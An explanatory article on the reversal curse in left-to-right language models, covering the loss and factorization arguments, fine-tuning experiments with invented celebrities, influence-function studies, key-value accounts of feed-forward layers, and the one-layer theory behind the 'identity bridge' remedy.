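# Directional asymmetries in what left-to-right language models learn

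## How a left-to-right model is trained, and what direction means

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train most such models from left to right, which means the network receives the beginning of a passage and predicts what comes next. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that this is still the dominant design. It is associated with two asymmetries. First, a left-to-right model that has learned a fact in the order "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B, a failure known as the reversal curse. Second, a network that learns to predict text forward is slightly more accurate than an identical network that learns to predict the same text backward.

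The best-known example of the reversal curse dates from 2023 and concerns GPT-4, a model from the company OpenAI. When Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 who Tom Cruise's mother is, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it failed to name Tom Cruise. (Across many celebrities, it went from child to parent far more reliably than from parent to child.)

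Both questions depend on the same fact, so the failure is odd. GPT-4 had the mother's name, since it could produce it. Such models can also reverse a statement they are given in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues tested this on GPT-3, an older and weaker model, by giving it statements about invented people and having it restate each one from the other end. The smallest version scored 100% in one direction and 96.67% in the other, and the three larger versions scored 100% in both. They guessed that GPT-4 failed because the training text mostly mentions the celebrity first and the parent second, but they could not inspect that text, so the explanation for Tom Cruise stayed tentative.

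### Tokens, the causal mask and the loss

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 model that researchers still use for such experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A common name may be one token, and a rare surname three or four. At every position, the network outputs 50,257 probabilities, one for each token that could come next. Training changes the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

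*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Plato taught Aristotle". If each word is one token, a left-to-right model is trained to predict "Plato" from a start marker alone, "taught" from "Plato", and "Aristotle" from "Plato taught". Each word is a prediction target, meaning a token on which training computes an error.

The network makes all three predictions in one pass. It is a transformer, in which each position gathers information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. Without a restriction, the position that predicts "taught" could copy the word from the next position. The causal mask prevents this by blocking each position from using anything to its right. The three input positions (the start marker, "Plato" and "taught") form nine ordered pairs, counting each position paired with itself. The mask allows six and blocks the three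 in which an earlier position would draw on a later one. The network therefore computes everything at the position of "Plato" without using "Aristotle".

Suppose the network gives the three words probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5. The cross-entropy loss of a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the losses are 4.61, 1.61 and 0.69. They add up to 6.91 and average 2.30. In general, for a text of *n* tokens,

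$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}.$$

The perplexity here is 10, meaning that the network's uncertainty at each step was, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A network that gave every token in the GPT-2 vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.82 and a perplexity of 50,257. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) trained a mid-sized model on English web text that reached a loss of 2.88, a perplexity of about 18.

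The loss formula is the same for both reading directions. If the developers reverse the token order of every training passage, the same code trains a model that predicts the preceding token in the original text. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that the mask doesn't make the training objective directional either, although it presupposes a reading order.

### Why the total should be the same in both directions

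The chain rule of probability lets one split the probability of a whole text into a product of predictions, starting from either end:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_{t+1},\dots,x_n).$$

Each way of splitting a sequence's probability into per-token factors is a factorization. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that perplexity is the same under all of them. Each factor is the joint probability of the tokens so far, including the new one, divided by the joint probability of those tokens without it. When the factors are multiplied, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the probability of the full sequence. The argument works for any order, including scrambled ones, so all six orders of predicting three tokens give the same perplexity. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory,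 had already noted the forward-backward case in 1951.

Papadopoulos and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Their "language" consists of the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, all equally likely and written with a two-digit answer, such as 3 × 4 = 12. An exact forward model has a loss of ln 9, or about 2.20, on each factor and zero on the answer, because the factors determine it. The total loss is about 4.39.

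An exact backward model predicts the final 2 first. Twelve of the 81 products end in 2, so the loss on this digit is ln(81/12), or 1.91. Four of those twelve products equal 12, so the loss on the digit 1 is ln 3, or 1.10. One of those four has 4 as its second factor, so the loss on the 4 is ln 4, or 1.39. The remaining 3 is then certain and adds no loss. The unrounded losses sum to 4.39, the same total as in the forward direction, but they are distributed differently across the tokens.

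The equality holds only if both models have to predict every token. Luo and colleagues found that several earlier comparisons left out the start marker, so neither model had to predict its own first token. In the multiplication example, this would remove 2.20 from the forward total and 1.91 from the backward total, so the totals of two perfect models would differ.

Real models are not exact. Averaged over texts, the total loss of a model equals the entropy of the text, which is the unpredictability that no model can remove, plus a penalty for the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D below). The entropy is the same in both directions, so it drops out when one subtracts the backward loss from the forward loss:

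$$\mathcal{L}^{\rightarrow}-\mathcal{L}^{\leftarrow}=D(P\,\|\,P^{\rightarrow})-D(P\,\|\,P^{\leftarrow}).$$

Text holds the same amount of information in both directions, so any gap between forward and backward models that remains in a careful set-up comes from what the networks manage to learn or represent.

A text can be much harder to predict in one direction than in the other. If it gives two large prime numbers and then their product, a model reading forward can predict the product by multiplying, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proves that if some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, as cryptographers assume, then predictors with realistic limits on computing time must do worse in one order than in the other, even though a predictor without such limits would do equally well overall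 in both.

### Which predictions one sentence trains

A good forward model cannot necessarily be used backward, even though the forward and backward factorizations describe the same probability. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, show why with a text of just two tokens. Left-to-right training raises P(x₁) and P(x₂ | x₁). By the chain rule, their product should equal P(x₂) times P(x₁ | x₂), but the network produces P(x₁ | x₂), if at all, from a different input, and training never checks it. They call this mismatch the factorization curse and treat the reversal curse as one instance of it.

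The source, A, is the entity that comes first in the training sentence, and the target, B, is the one that comes later. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) keeps these labels whatever the order of the later question. A forward question gives A and asks for B, and a reverse question gives B and asks for A. If the training sentence is "Plato taught Aristotle", Plato is the source in either case, and "Who taught Aristotle?" is the reverse question.

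| Prediction | Does left-to-right training on "Plato taught Aristotle" compute a loss on it? |
|---|---|
| "Plato" after the start marker | Yes, but with no mention of Aristotle in view |
| "Aristotle" after "Plato taught" | Yes |
| "Plato" in the gap before "taught Aristotle" | No: the causal mask closes off the words to the right |
| "Plato" after "Aristotle was taught by" | No: this needs a text in the other order |

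The last two rows describe different tasks, though they are easy to confuse. A model that predicts previous tokens fills the gap before "taught Aristotle", using the backward factorization of the original sentence. Answering a reverse question means continuing a new sentence in which Aristotle comes first. Jeon and colleagues argue that the same distinction matters for models that learn by filling in masked words. Practice at recovering A in "[blank] is B" does not by itself explain success at "B is [blank]", where the known word is on the other side of the blank.

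In one sense, a forward model does contain the reverse answer. Someone could use it to score "Plato taught Aristotle", "Homer taught Aristotle" and so on for every conceivable teacher, then pick the most probable sentence. Bayes' rule guarantees that this would give the right answer if the model were exact. But the search is run from outside the model, which does not search this way when it answers "Who taught Aristotle?" in the ordinary way.

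An experiment by Coda-Forno and colleagues supports the table's account of what is missing. They trained models on facts about fictional celebrities by hiding some words and having the models restore them. When any part of the sentence could be masked, a model that reads in both directions answered 86.4% of reverse questions correctly, and a left-to-right model that received a masked copy of each sentence before the intact one answered 45.0% correctly. When the source was never masked, no training example required working it out from the target, and reverse accuracy fell to 0%.

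"A is B" is shorthand, and reversing a real sentence often changes its meaning. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" means something quite different with its halves swapped. Kitouni and colleagues make a similar point with "Alice likes Bob", which does not imply that Bob likes Alice. A model that does not reverse such sentences is behaving correctly. The reversal curse concerns only questions whose answer follows from the trained fact.

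### Stored facts, average loss and reversed prompts

GPT-3 could reverse a statement in its prompt, but GPT-4 could not reverse one it had presumably learned in training. Researchers call the first kind of knowledge in-context, because it is in the text the model is processing, and the second in-weights, because training has stored it in the network. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022) made this distinction before anyone had named the reversal curse.

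In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts about fictional celebrities, once in the prompt and once through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small body of text. The model then had to pick the right name from four, given the description. It was nearly perfect with the facts in the prompt. After fine-tuning in one order, it scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it always chose names that it had been trained to predict after a description in other examples.

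The failure was less complete on a set of interlocking facts about categories, where fine-tuning alone gave some above-chance reversal. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that other facts in the set helped indirectly. For example, a separate sentence saying that eagles have wings may help a model get from "birds include eagles" to "eagles are a type of bird". This matters for test design because a correct reverse answer need not come from the reversed fact.

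The reversal curse is a single model's failure to retrieve a particular fact stored in its weights. The forward-backward gap is the difference in average loss between two models, one trained in each direction. That average covers every token of whole texts, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with who is whose mother. The gap is also small. For English, Papadopoulos and colleagues measured a loss of 2.88 forward and 2.902 backward. A difference of that size could not turn a reliable answer into a failure, and a model could fail every reverse question about rare names with hardly any effect on its average loss.

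Models also show a directional weakness when working with text in the prompt, independent of any stored facts. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, gave models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families short strings of letters and digits and asked for the character to the right or left of a given one. The models did better with the character to the right. They also copied strings forward more accurately than backward, and the Llama models had the same trouble when outputting lists of software changes in reverse order.

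Veitsman and colleagues traced the copying difference to attention heads. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, while anti-induction heads copy what came before it. Disabling the induction heads severely impaired forward copying but barely affected backward copying, and disabling the anti-induction heads had the opposite effect. Ordinary training seems to make induction heads stronger than anti-induction heads. When the researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on the copying tasks, the left-right difference largely disappeared, so the architecture does not impose it.

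Because of this weakness, models also can't reliably reverse everything in their prompts. They can easily restate one short sentence starting from its other end, but reciting a fifty-character string backward is harder. If a model fails a reverse question when the relevant text is in its prompt, the reversal curse is not the cause.

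## Teaching a model a fact in one order and asking for it in the other

Berglund and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4's training text, so they also trained models on facts they had made up. They then knew every training sentence that stated each fact, and which half of the fact came first.

### Invented celebrities and reversed instructions

GPT-4 generated the names ("Daphne Barrington") and the descriptions ("the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), and the researchers paired them at random. Thirty pairs always appeared with the name first, and thirty others with the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". A further thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, only so that a model could learn that such sentences occur in either order. Each fact had thirty paraphrases in each order used for it, making 3,600 short documents in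 all.

After fine-tuning GPT-3 on these documents, the team asked for the facts in new wordings and accepted only exact matches. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, scored as follows, averaged over several fine-tuning runs:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

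The 50.0% is low partly because the scoring required an exact match, and a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. That does not explain the 0.0% next to it, where the answer was a name. Guessing at random among the thirty names in the group would have scored 3.3%. GPT-3 scored lower, probably because, like Gemini, it favored names it had learned to produce after other descriptions.

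A model that can't produce the right name when given the description might still have learned to assign that name a higher probability. Berglund and colleagues tested this with the facts that had been taught name first. They gave the model each description and compared the log probability of the correct name with that of a random wrong one. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, each fine-tuned three times. Neither a paired t-test, which compares averages, nor a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, showed a significant difference in any of the twelve runs.

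In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct names and −10.28 for the wrong ones, both equivalent to a probability of roughly one in 30,000. The correct names were slightly less probable in eleven of the twelve runs, but these results are not independent, because all twelve runs used the same thirty facts. There was no sign that the correct names had become more probable, though thirty facts are too few to rule out a very small increase.

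In the celebrity experiment, the model had to give a description in one direction and a name in the other, so the two tests differed in more than order. Another experiment by the same group removed this difference. It used instructions for answering questions, such as an instruction to answer "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web". One data set put the question before the answer in every instruction, and the other put the answer first ("Answer with ... when you see ..."). Each data set contained 1,100 instructions. For 1,000 of them, it also included the question followed by its answer, so the model could learn what the instructions meant.

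The test used the remaining 100 questions and was the same for both groups, so only the order of the earlier instructions differed. Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights answered more than 80% correctly if the instructions had put the question first, and less than 7% if they had put the answer first. The few correct answers in the second case were probably guesses. The answers are related in meaning to their questions, so a model that repeats a plausible answer from training will sometimes be right. With longer training, the score for answer-first instructions fluctuated between 0 and 7% and did not improve.

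Berglund and colleagues concede that a negative result like this is hard to prove, since some untried set-up might work. They tried quite a few:

| Change to the celebrity experiment | Outcome for reverse questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights | Correct name no likelier than a random one at any size |
| Four learning rates and five batch sizes on the smallest GPT-3 | Near 0% throughout |
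| Another model family (Llama-1, 7 billion weights) | Near 0% |
| 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases per fact, 40,000 documents in all | 0.0% for both groups |
| Prompt tuning, which leaves the weights alone and trains artificial input vectors instead | True reversals no likelier than mismatched ones |

The paraphrases and the thirty facts given in both orders were also meant to help, and every GPT-3 run included them. The larger data set was the least thoroughly tested of the attempts, with a single run on the smallest model.

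### Training from scratch, and an estimate for pretraining

Two other groups reported the same effect in August and September 2023. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch so that no earlier training could interfere. They used biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, covering birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, and the person's name always came first.

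They also trained the models on tens of thousands of reverse questions and answers about half of the people ("Give me the first name of the person born on ...") and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the other half was still near zero, even in the easiest version, which gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. With five differently worded and shuffled biographies per person, models answered more than 96% of forward questions correctly. Enlarging the data to 5 million people and the models by a factor of 5.5 did not help with the reverse questions, and neither did switching from the GPT-2 design to those of Llama or Mistral.

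Accuracy rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li moved the name later in the biography, for example to the closing sentence, so that it first appeared after facts about the person. Repeating the full name in every sentence did not help, even though the name then followed facts about the person from the second sentence on. A likely reason is that a model can predict a repeated name by copying it from earlier in the text, so it is not trained to infer the name from a birth date.

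They conclude that generative models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", and attribute this to left-to-right training. That claim is too absolute, since training on masked sentences enabled Coda-Forno and colleagues' left-to-right model to answer nearly half of its reverse questions.

Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*. It produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. With Bible verses, it could find the preceding verse by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. This was possible because Bible texts online often have numbers both before and after a verse.

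In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) studied ordinary pretrained models with up to 52 billion weights. An influence function estimates how much a training passage raises the probability of a particular output, without retraining the model. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the most influential passages for an 810-million-weight model consistently contained a similar phrase followed by the name George Washington.

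They then wrote their own passages about Zorald Pfaff, first president of the fictional Republic of Astrobia. Rewording a passage hardly changed its estimated influence as long as the name came after the office. If the name came first, the estimated influence fell sharply. The remaining influence was the same when the researchers deleted the presidency from the passage. The reversed sentence made the words "Zorald Pfaff" a little more likely in general but didn't connect them with the office. The researchers found the same pattern with an invented chemical fact.

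The effect also appeared for a prompt that asked for a translation from English into Mandarin, where passages with the English first had the most influence. In one example, putting the Mandarin first reduced the influence score from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 of a passage with no English.

These are estimates of the effect of a small change to the finished weights. Grosse and colleagues warn that a model could still learn to generalize across word orders through processes the method does not capture. Berglund and colleagues trained their models, but on artificial sentences added at the end of training. Each study's strengths make up fairly well for the other's limitations.

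### Objections to the experiments

Neither the small training set of thirty facts nor the general weakness of fine-tuning seems to explain the asymmetry. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, called fine-tuning "less reliable for factual recall" than putting the text in the prompt, but a general weakness would affect both directions. GPT-3 reproduced the description-first facts 96.7% of the time in the trained order, so it had learned them. The asymmetry also appears in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, which used 5 million biographies.

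The writer Andrew Mayne objected to the format of the training data. OpenAI's fine-tuning service took each example as a prompt and a completion, and Berglund and colleagues had split their sentences between the two. If the service had computed a loss only on the completion, the model would not have been trained to produce the first half of a sentence. Mayne reported better results when he left the prompt empty, and got a model to connect an invented book with Tom Cruise.

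In the original experiment, however, the loss covered the prompts as well. Leaving them out would have made little difference, because a model predicts an opening name before it sees the description. Mayne's own test has a further problem, because training on a single famous name may make that name more likely after any question. Only a comparison with other names, like the one Berglund and colleagues ran, can distinguish this effect from a learned connection.

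Scoring is a more serious concern, because all the tests on GPT-3 measured whether the model would produce the name, and a model may recognize an answer that it can't produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones unaided. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models. The scoring format doesn't explain the failures of the fine-tuned models, since the reverse test that Gemini failed was itself multiple-choice. So results for newly taught facts may not apply to facts that a model saw many times in pretraining. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of invented celebrities and found that reversal also depended heavily on how the training documents were structured.

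In an early abstract, Berglund and colleagues described models' inability to reverse a fact as "a basic failure of logical deduction", because if A is identical to B, then B is identical to A. A reader of the linguistics blog Language Log pointed out that "is" can also express membership of a class, or a property that holds only for a time, as in "Biden is President". A model that has read one sentence about a composer may therefore have no grounds for assuming that the description fits only that composer.

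The later version of the paper makes a more careful argument that does not depend on "is" meaning identity. People vary the order in which they state things, so a text that contains "A is B" makes "B is A" more likely to turn up elsewhere. A good predictor of text should therefore raise the probability of the reversed sentence, but GPT-3 did not raise it at all. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids the question of what "is" means by defining the failure in terms of a relation and its inverse, such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of".

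That still leaves open whether models fail because they don't understand inverses. To test this, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models from scratch on text about invented people. For thousands of groups of people, the text stated each relationship from both sides ("A is the father of B", "B is the son of A"). For another 500 groups it stated only one side, and they questioned the models about these groups.

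Suppose the training text said only that A is the father of B. To answer "Who is the son of A?", the model has to use the fact that "son" is the inverse of "father", but B still comes after A, as it did in training. In favorable settings, the models answered more than 95% of such questions correctly. "Who is the father of B?" uses the same word as the training sentence and requires no inference, but the model has to get from B to A, and accuracy was far lower. Symmetric relations such as "friend" gave the same pattern.

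So these models had learned the logic but failed when the order changed. The experiment also strengthens one of Berglund and colleagues' negative results. Their hint had only thirty facts in both orders. Zhu and colleagues supplied thousands, and their models still did not extend the pattern to facts they had seen in only one order. But when the text stated a person's job in both orders, the results in the two directions were nearly equal. The main limits are that most results rest on a single training run, and that Zhu and colleagues did not measure the gap between directions in any pretrained model.

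### When the fact is in the prompt

GPT-3 reversed statements in its prompt almost perfectly, so it could evidently parse the sentences, treat the description as picking out the person, and produce the name. If its failure after fine-tuning came from the meaning of "is" or a lack of logic, it should have failed here too. Fine-tuning had not taught the model to retrieve the stored name from the description.

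The in-context test was easy, though. The statement came immediately before the question, and three worked examples showed the model what to do, so it could copy the name from a sentence it had just read. Smaller models can fail even at similar tasks. When Zhu and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 model prompts of the form "A is the father of B. B is the son of", it completed 6% of them correctly. After further training on 50,000 of their synthetic samples, it completed 99% correctly. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) used a similar father-and-son test on small models. A GPT-2-style model improved more slowly on the reversed version than a model with a memory for whole sentences, though the two improved at almost the same rate when the order stayed the same. Models learn to reverse statements in context during training, and they need enough suitable text to do so.

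Larger prompts make the task harder. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) modified a Qwen model with half a billion weights to run its middle layers once for each step of a problem. The prompt contains a scrambled table such as "Ben passes to Max. Max passes to Eve", and the model has to follow the chain for a given number of steps. The model learned the forward direction well, where each step means finding a name on the left of an entry and reading off the name on the right.

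To go backward, the model had to find the name on the right and output the one on the left. Under several training schedules, it made some progress on the early steps and then stalled. When Shapiro rewrote the table from the other side, so that each backward step became a forward lookup, the model got 63 of 64 problems right. The difficulty was therefore the direction of the lookup, not chaining the steps. Shapiro notes that this doesn't support any claim about the reversal curse itself, because the table is in the prompt and not in the weights. The result is also for one very small model.

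How models find a fact in the prompt may explain both the successes and the limits. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families short lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear" and recorded their internal state just before they answered a question. Changing the question from Alice to Bob shifted this state in a consistent direction, which depended on the fact's position in the list and hardly at all on the name. Zhou then asked models about the first fact in a completely different list and added the shift from "first fact" to "second fact" to their state. The models often answered with the content of the second fact. Across all pairs of positions in four-fact lists, such shifts produced the intended answer in 84.1% of cases for Qwen, 53.9% for Gemma and 36.2% for Llama. Random shifts of the same size almost never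 did.

With sentences like "Alice loves Bob", the model's state reflected which fact the question was about and which of the two roles it asked for. This would explain why a model can reverse a fact given in its prompt, since it can use either name to find the right sentence and then read off the half that answers the question. When the fact is stored only in the weights, the model has no sentence to look back at.

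A fact's position in a list also affects how easily a model retrieves it. In lists of up to eight facts, Zhou's shifts worked best for the first fact and worse toward the middle, where the internal states for neighboring facts are closer together. A prompt with only one statement is therefore the most favorable case, although Gemini did nearly as well with all of Lampinen and colleagues' facts in its prompt.

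## Why a training step on one order leaves the other unlearned

A model stores a fact learned in training only as a change to its weights, so explanations of the reversal curse start with what a training step changes.

A toy model has a vocabulary of four names: Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. It stores a score for every ordered pair of names, which helps determine how likely it is to answer with the second name when the first is in the prompt. To get the probabilities for a prompt, it exponentiates the four scores for the name in that prompt and divides each result by the sum of all four. All the scores start at zero, so every answer starts with a probability of 25%.

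We now train the model for one step on "Alice's husband is Bob". The gradient of the loss with respect to each name's score is the probability the model gave that name, minus 1 if the name is correct. Training moves the scores against the gradient, so with a step size of 1, Bob's score after Alice rises by 0.75 and the other three fall by 0.25. This raises Bob's probability from 25% to 48%. The scores that apply when Bob is in the prompt were not used in the prediction, so their gradient is zero, and Alice's probability given Bob stays at 25%.

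In a real network all names pass through the same layers, so this step would also change what the model outputs after "Bob". But no term in the loss favors "Alice" there. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic" because it may add information about Bob to the model's representation of Alice, which improves the current prediction, while adding information about Alice to the representation of Bob would help only with some later text. They note that a model could still have learned, from earlier training, to store both directions at once. Jeon and colleagues also attribute the failure to this missing signal.

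A loss that rewarded both directions would create a different problem, because it would also teach a model to write "tall is John" after reading "John is tall", as Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*.

### Feed-forward layers as one-way lookup

Much of what a transformer stores seems to sit in its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and hold about two thirds of the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe such a layer as a list of paired vectors, keys *k* and values *v*. Leaving out constant terms, its output for an input vector *x* is

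$$\text{FF}(x)=\sum_i \max(0,\;x\cdot k_i)\,v_i .$$

The more the input resembles a key, the more of the matching value the layer adds to its output. This value makes certain next tokens more likely.

Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. They sampled 160 keys and found the 25 text beginnings that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students recognized at least one pattern for every key, such as phrases about being part of a group. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the token that followed its key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

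This lookup runs in one direction because the layer compares its input with the keys and outputs values, and has no operation that takes a value and returns the key. If "Alice's husband is" activates a key whose value makes "Bob" more likely, the layer still needs a separate key for prompts about Bob, which training on reversed text would supply.

The evidence that single facts are stored in single key-value pairs is weaker. A match rate of 3.5% is far above chance but low, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any individual value. Berglund and colleagues therefore treat this work as circumstantial evidence. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the lookup view as one interpretation among others. *Deep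 sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes a path-finding task that transformers solve from memory in a way that is hard to explain as a series of lookups.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the two directions also rely on different layers. A network processes the words it has already read from the bottom layers upward, and works out the details of the next word in the top layers. In "George Washington was the first President", the network has already read the name when it predicts the rest, so the lower layers represent the name. When the name is the answer, the upper layers have to produce it. Different layers have different weights, so updating one representation does not directly update the other. They offer this as a hypothesis to explain their influence scores, and did not test it separately.

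### What the one-layer proofs establish

Zhu, Huang and colleagues proved the gradient argument for a one-layer transformer. Each sentence in their setup has three tokens: a name, an arrow for the relation, and another name. The training data contains some pairs in both orders and others in only one. As training continues, the probability of each trained answer approaches 1. For a pair that appeared in only one order, the probability of the reverse answer never exceeds 1/*M*, where *M* is the size of the vocabulary, so the model does no better than a random guess.

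The proof works because this model's prediction depends on a single row of a weight matrix, the row for the name in the prompt. If the training text contains only "A → B", B never comes first, so its row never changes. The weight from A to B grows with the logarithm of training time, while the weight from B to A stays at zero.

The model's design makes this result less surprising. The relation token only helps determine which earlier token the model attends to, and there is only one. The model therefore gives the same output for "Bob's wife" and "Bob's husband", so it could not apply a rule about inverse relations even if it had learned one from the two-way pairs.

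The team's experiments with deeper networks don't have this limitation. The researchers trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style network on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one order. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform guess on the missing directions. Given a single name, the network gave the name's partner a high score for every trained direction and a score close to zero for the untrained ones. Networks with 12 and 48 layers behaved the same way, as did networks trained on names of two or three tokens.

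Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyze a one-layer model that does use the relation in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. The model adds the scores from the name to the scores from the relation. They represent "wife" by the exact negative of the vector for "husband", which amounts to assuming that the model has already learned that the two relations are inverses. They also fix the attention so that the name and the relation always have equal weight.

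Many weight matrices would fit the training sentences perfectly. To determine which one training finds, Ma and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem about gradient descent with small steps. Under this theorem, the weights tend, apart from their overall size, toward the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that score every correct answer above every wrong one by a fixed margin. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Minimizing it favors matrices built from a few repeated patterns.

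Suppose the training text contains only "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Carol's husband is Dave". Solving the minimization for these two couples gives the following weights, up to a constant factor:

| In the prompt | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Carol | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.42 | 0.58 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "husband" | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

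For "Alice's husband", adding the rows for Alice and "husband" gives Bob a score of 0.75 and everyone else −0.25. For "Bob's wife", subtracting the row for "husband" from Bob's row gives Alice and Carol 0.17 each, and Bob and Dave −0.17 each. The model scores both wives above both husbands, but it doesn't distinguish Alice from Carol. Ma and colleagues prove that this tie between the wives occurs for any number of couples.

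### Adding sentences that contain no new facts

The same theory led Ma and colleagues to a remedy. They added sentences that map each person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", which they call an identity bridge. These sentences say nothing about who is married to whom. But they change the solution:

| In the prompt | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
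| Alice | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Carol | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bob | −0.14 | −0.58 | 0.86 | −0.14 |
| Dave | −0.58 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.86 |
| "husband" | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

For "Bob's wife", Alice now scores 0.86, Carol 0.42, Bob −0.14 and Dave −1.14. Alice and Carol would tie if not for their weights from Bob, which are both negative but 0.44 higher for Alice.

To see where the 0.44 comes from, reduce each block of the table to one number: how much a name favors the member of its own couple over the member of the other. Call this number *g* for the untrained block, from husbands to wives. Put the answers in rows (wives, then husbands) and the names in the prompt in columns, in the same order. Without and with the bridge, the four numbers are

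$$\begin{pmatrix}0&g\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&g\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The nuclear norm of the left matrix is 1 + |*g*|, which is smallest at *g* = 0. The norm of the right matrix is about 2.24 when *g* = 0 but 2 when *g* = 1, because its four entries are then equal and form a single repeated pattern. Minimizing the norm therefore raises *g*. It stops at 0.44 because the model must also rank Bob above Alice as the answer to "the name of Bob".

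In Ma and colleagues' model, each name has one vector for when it is in the prompt and another for when it is a possible answer, and the score depends on how well the two align. The marriage sentence aligns Alice-in-the-prompt with Bob-as-answer. The bridge sentences, such as "The name of Bob is Bob", align each person's two vectors with each other. Together, these sentences also align Bob-in-the-prompt with Alice-as-answer, although none of them trains that pair directly. The toy model at the start of this section would not benefit from the bridge sentences, because it stores a separate number for every ordered pair. Training it on "The name of Bob is Bob" would lower Alice and Carol equally as answers.

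In a one-layer transformer trained on ten pairs, the bridge worked as predicted, and the model solved all the reverse tests. For a realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights, on 100 randomly matched couples. They used three kinds of question and answer:

| Question | Answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob | The fact itself, repeated six times |
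| The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice | Bridge for Alice |
| The name of Bob is? | Bob | Bridge for Bob |

Accuracy at naming the wife of Bob was about 50%, compared with about zero after training on the marriages alone. A parent-and-child version gave similar results.

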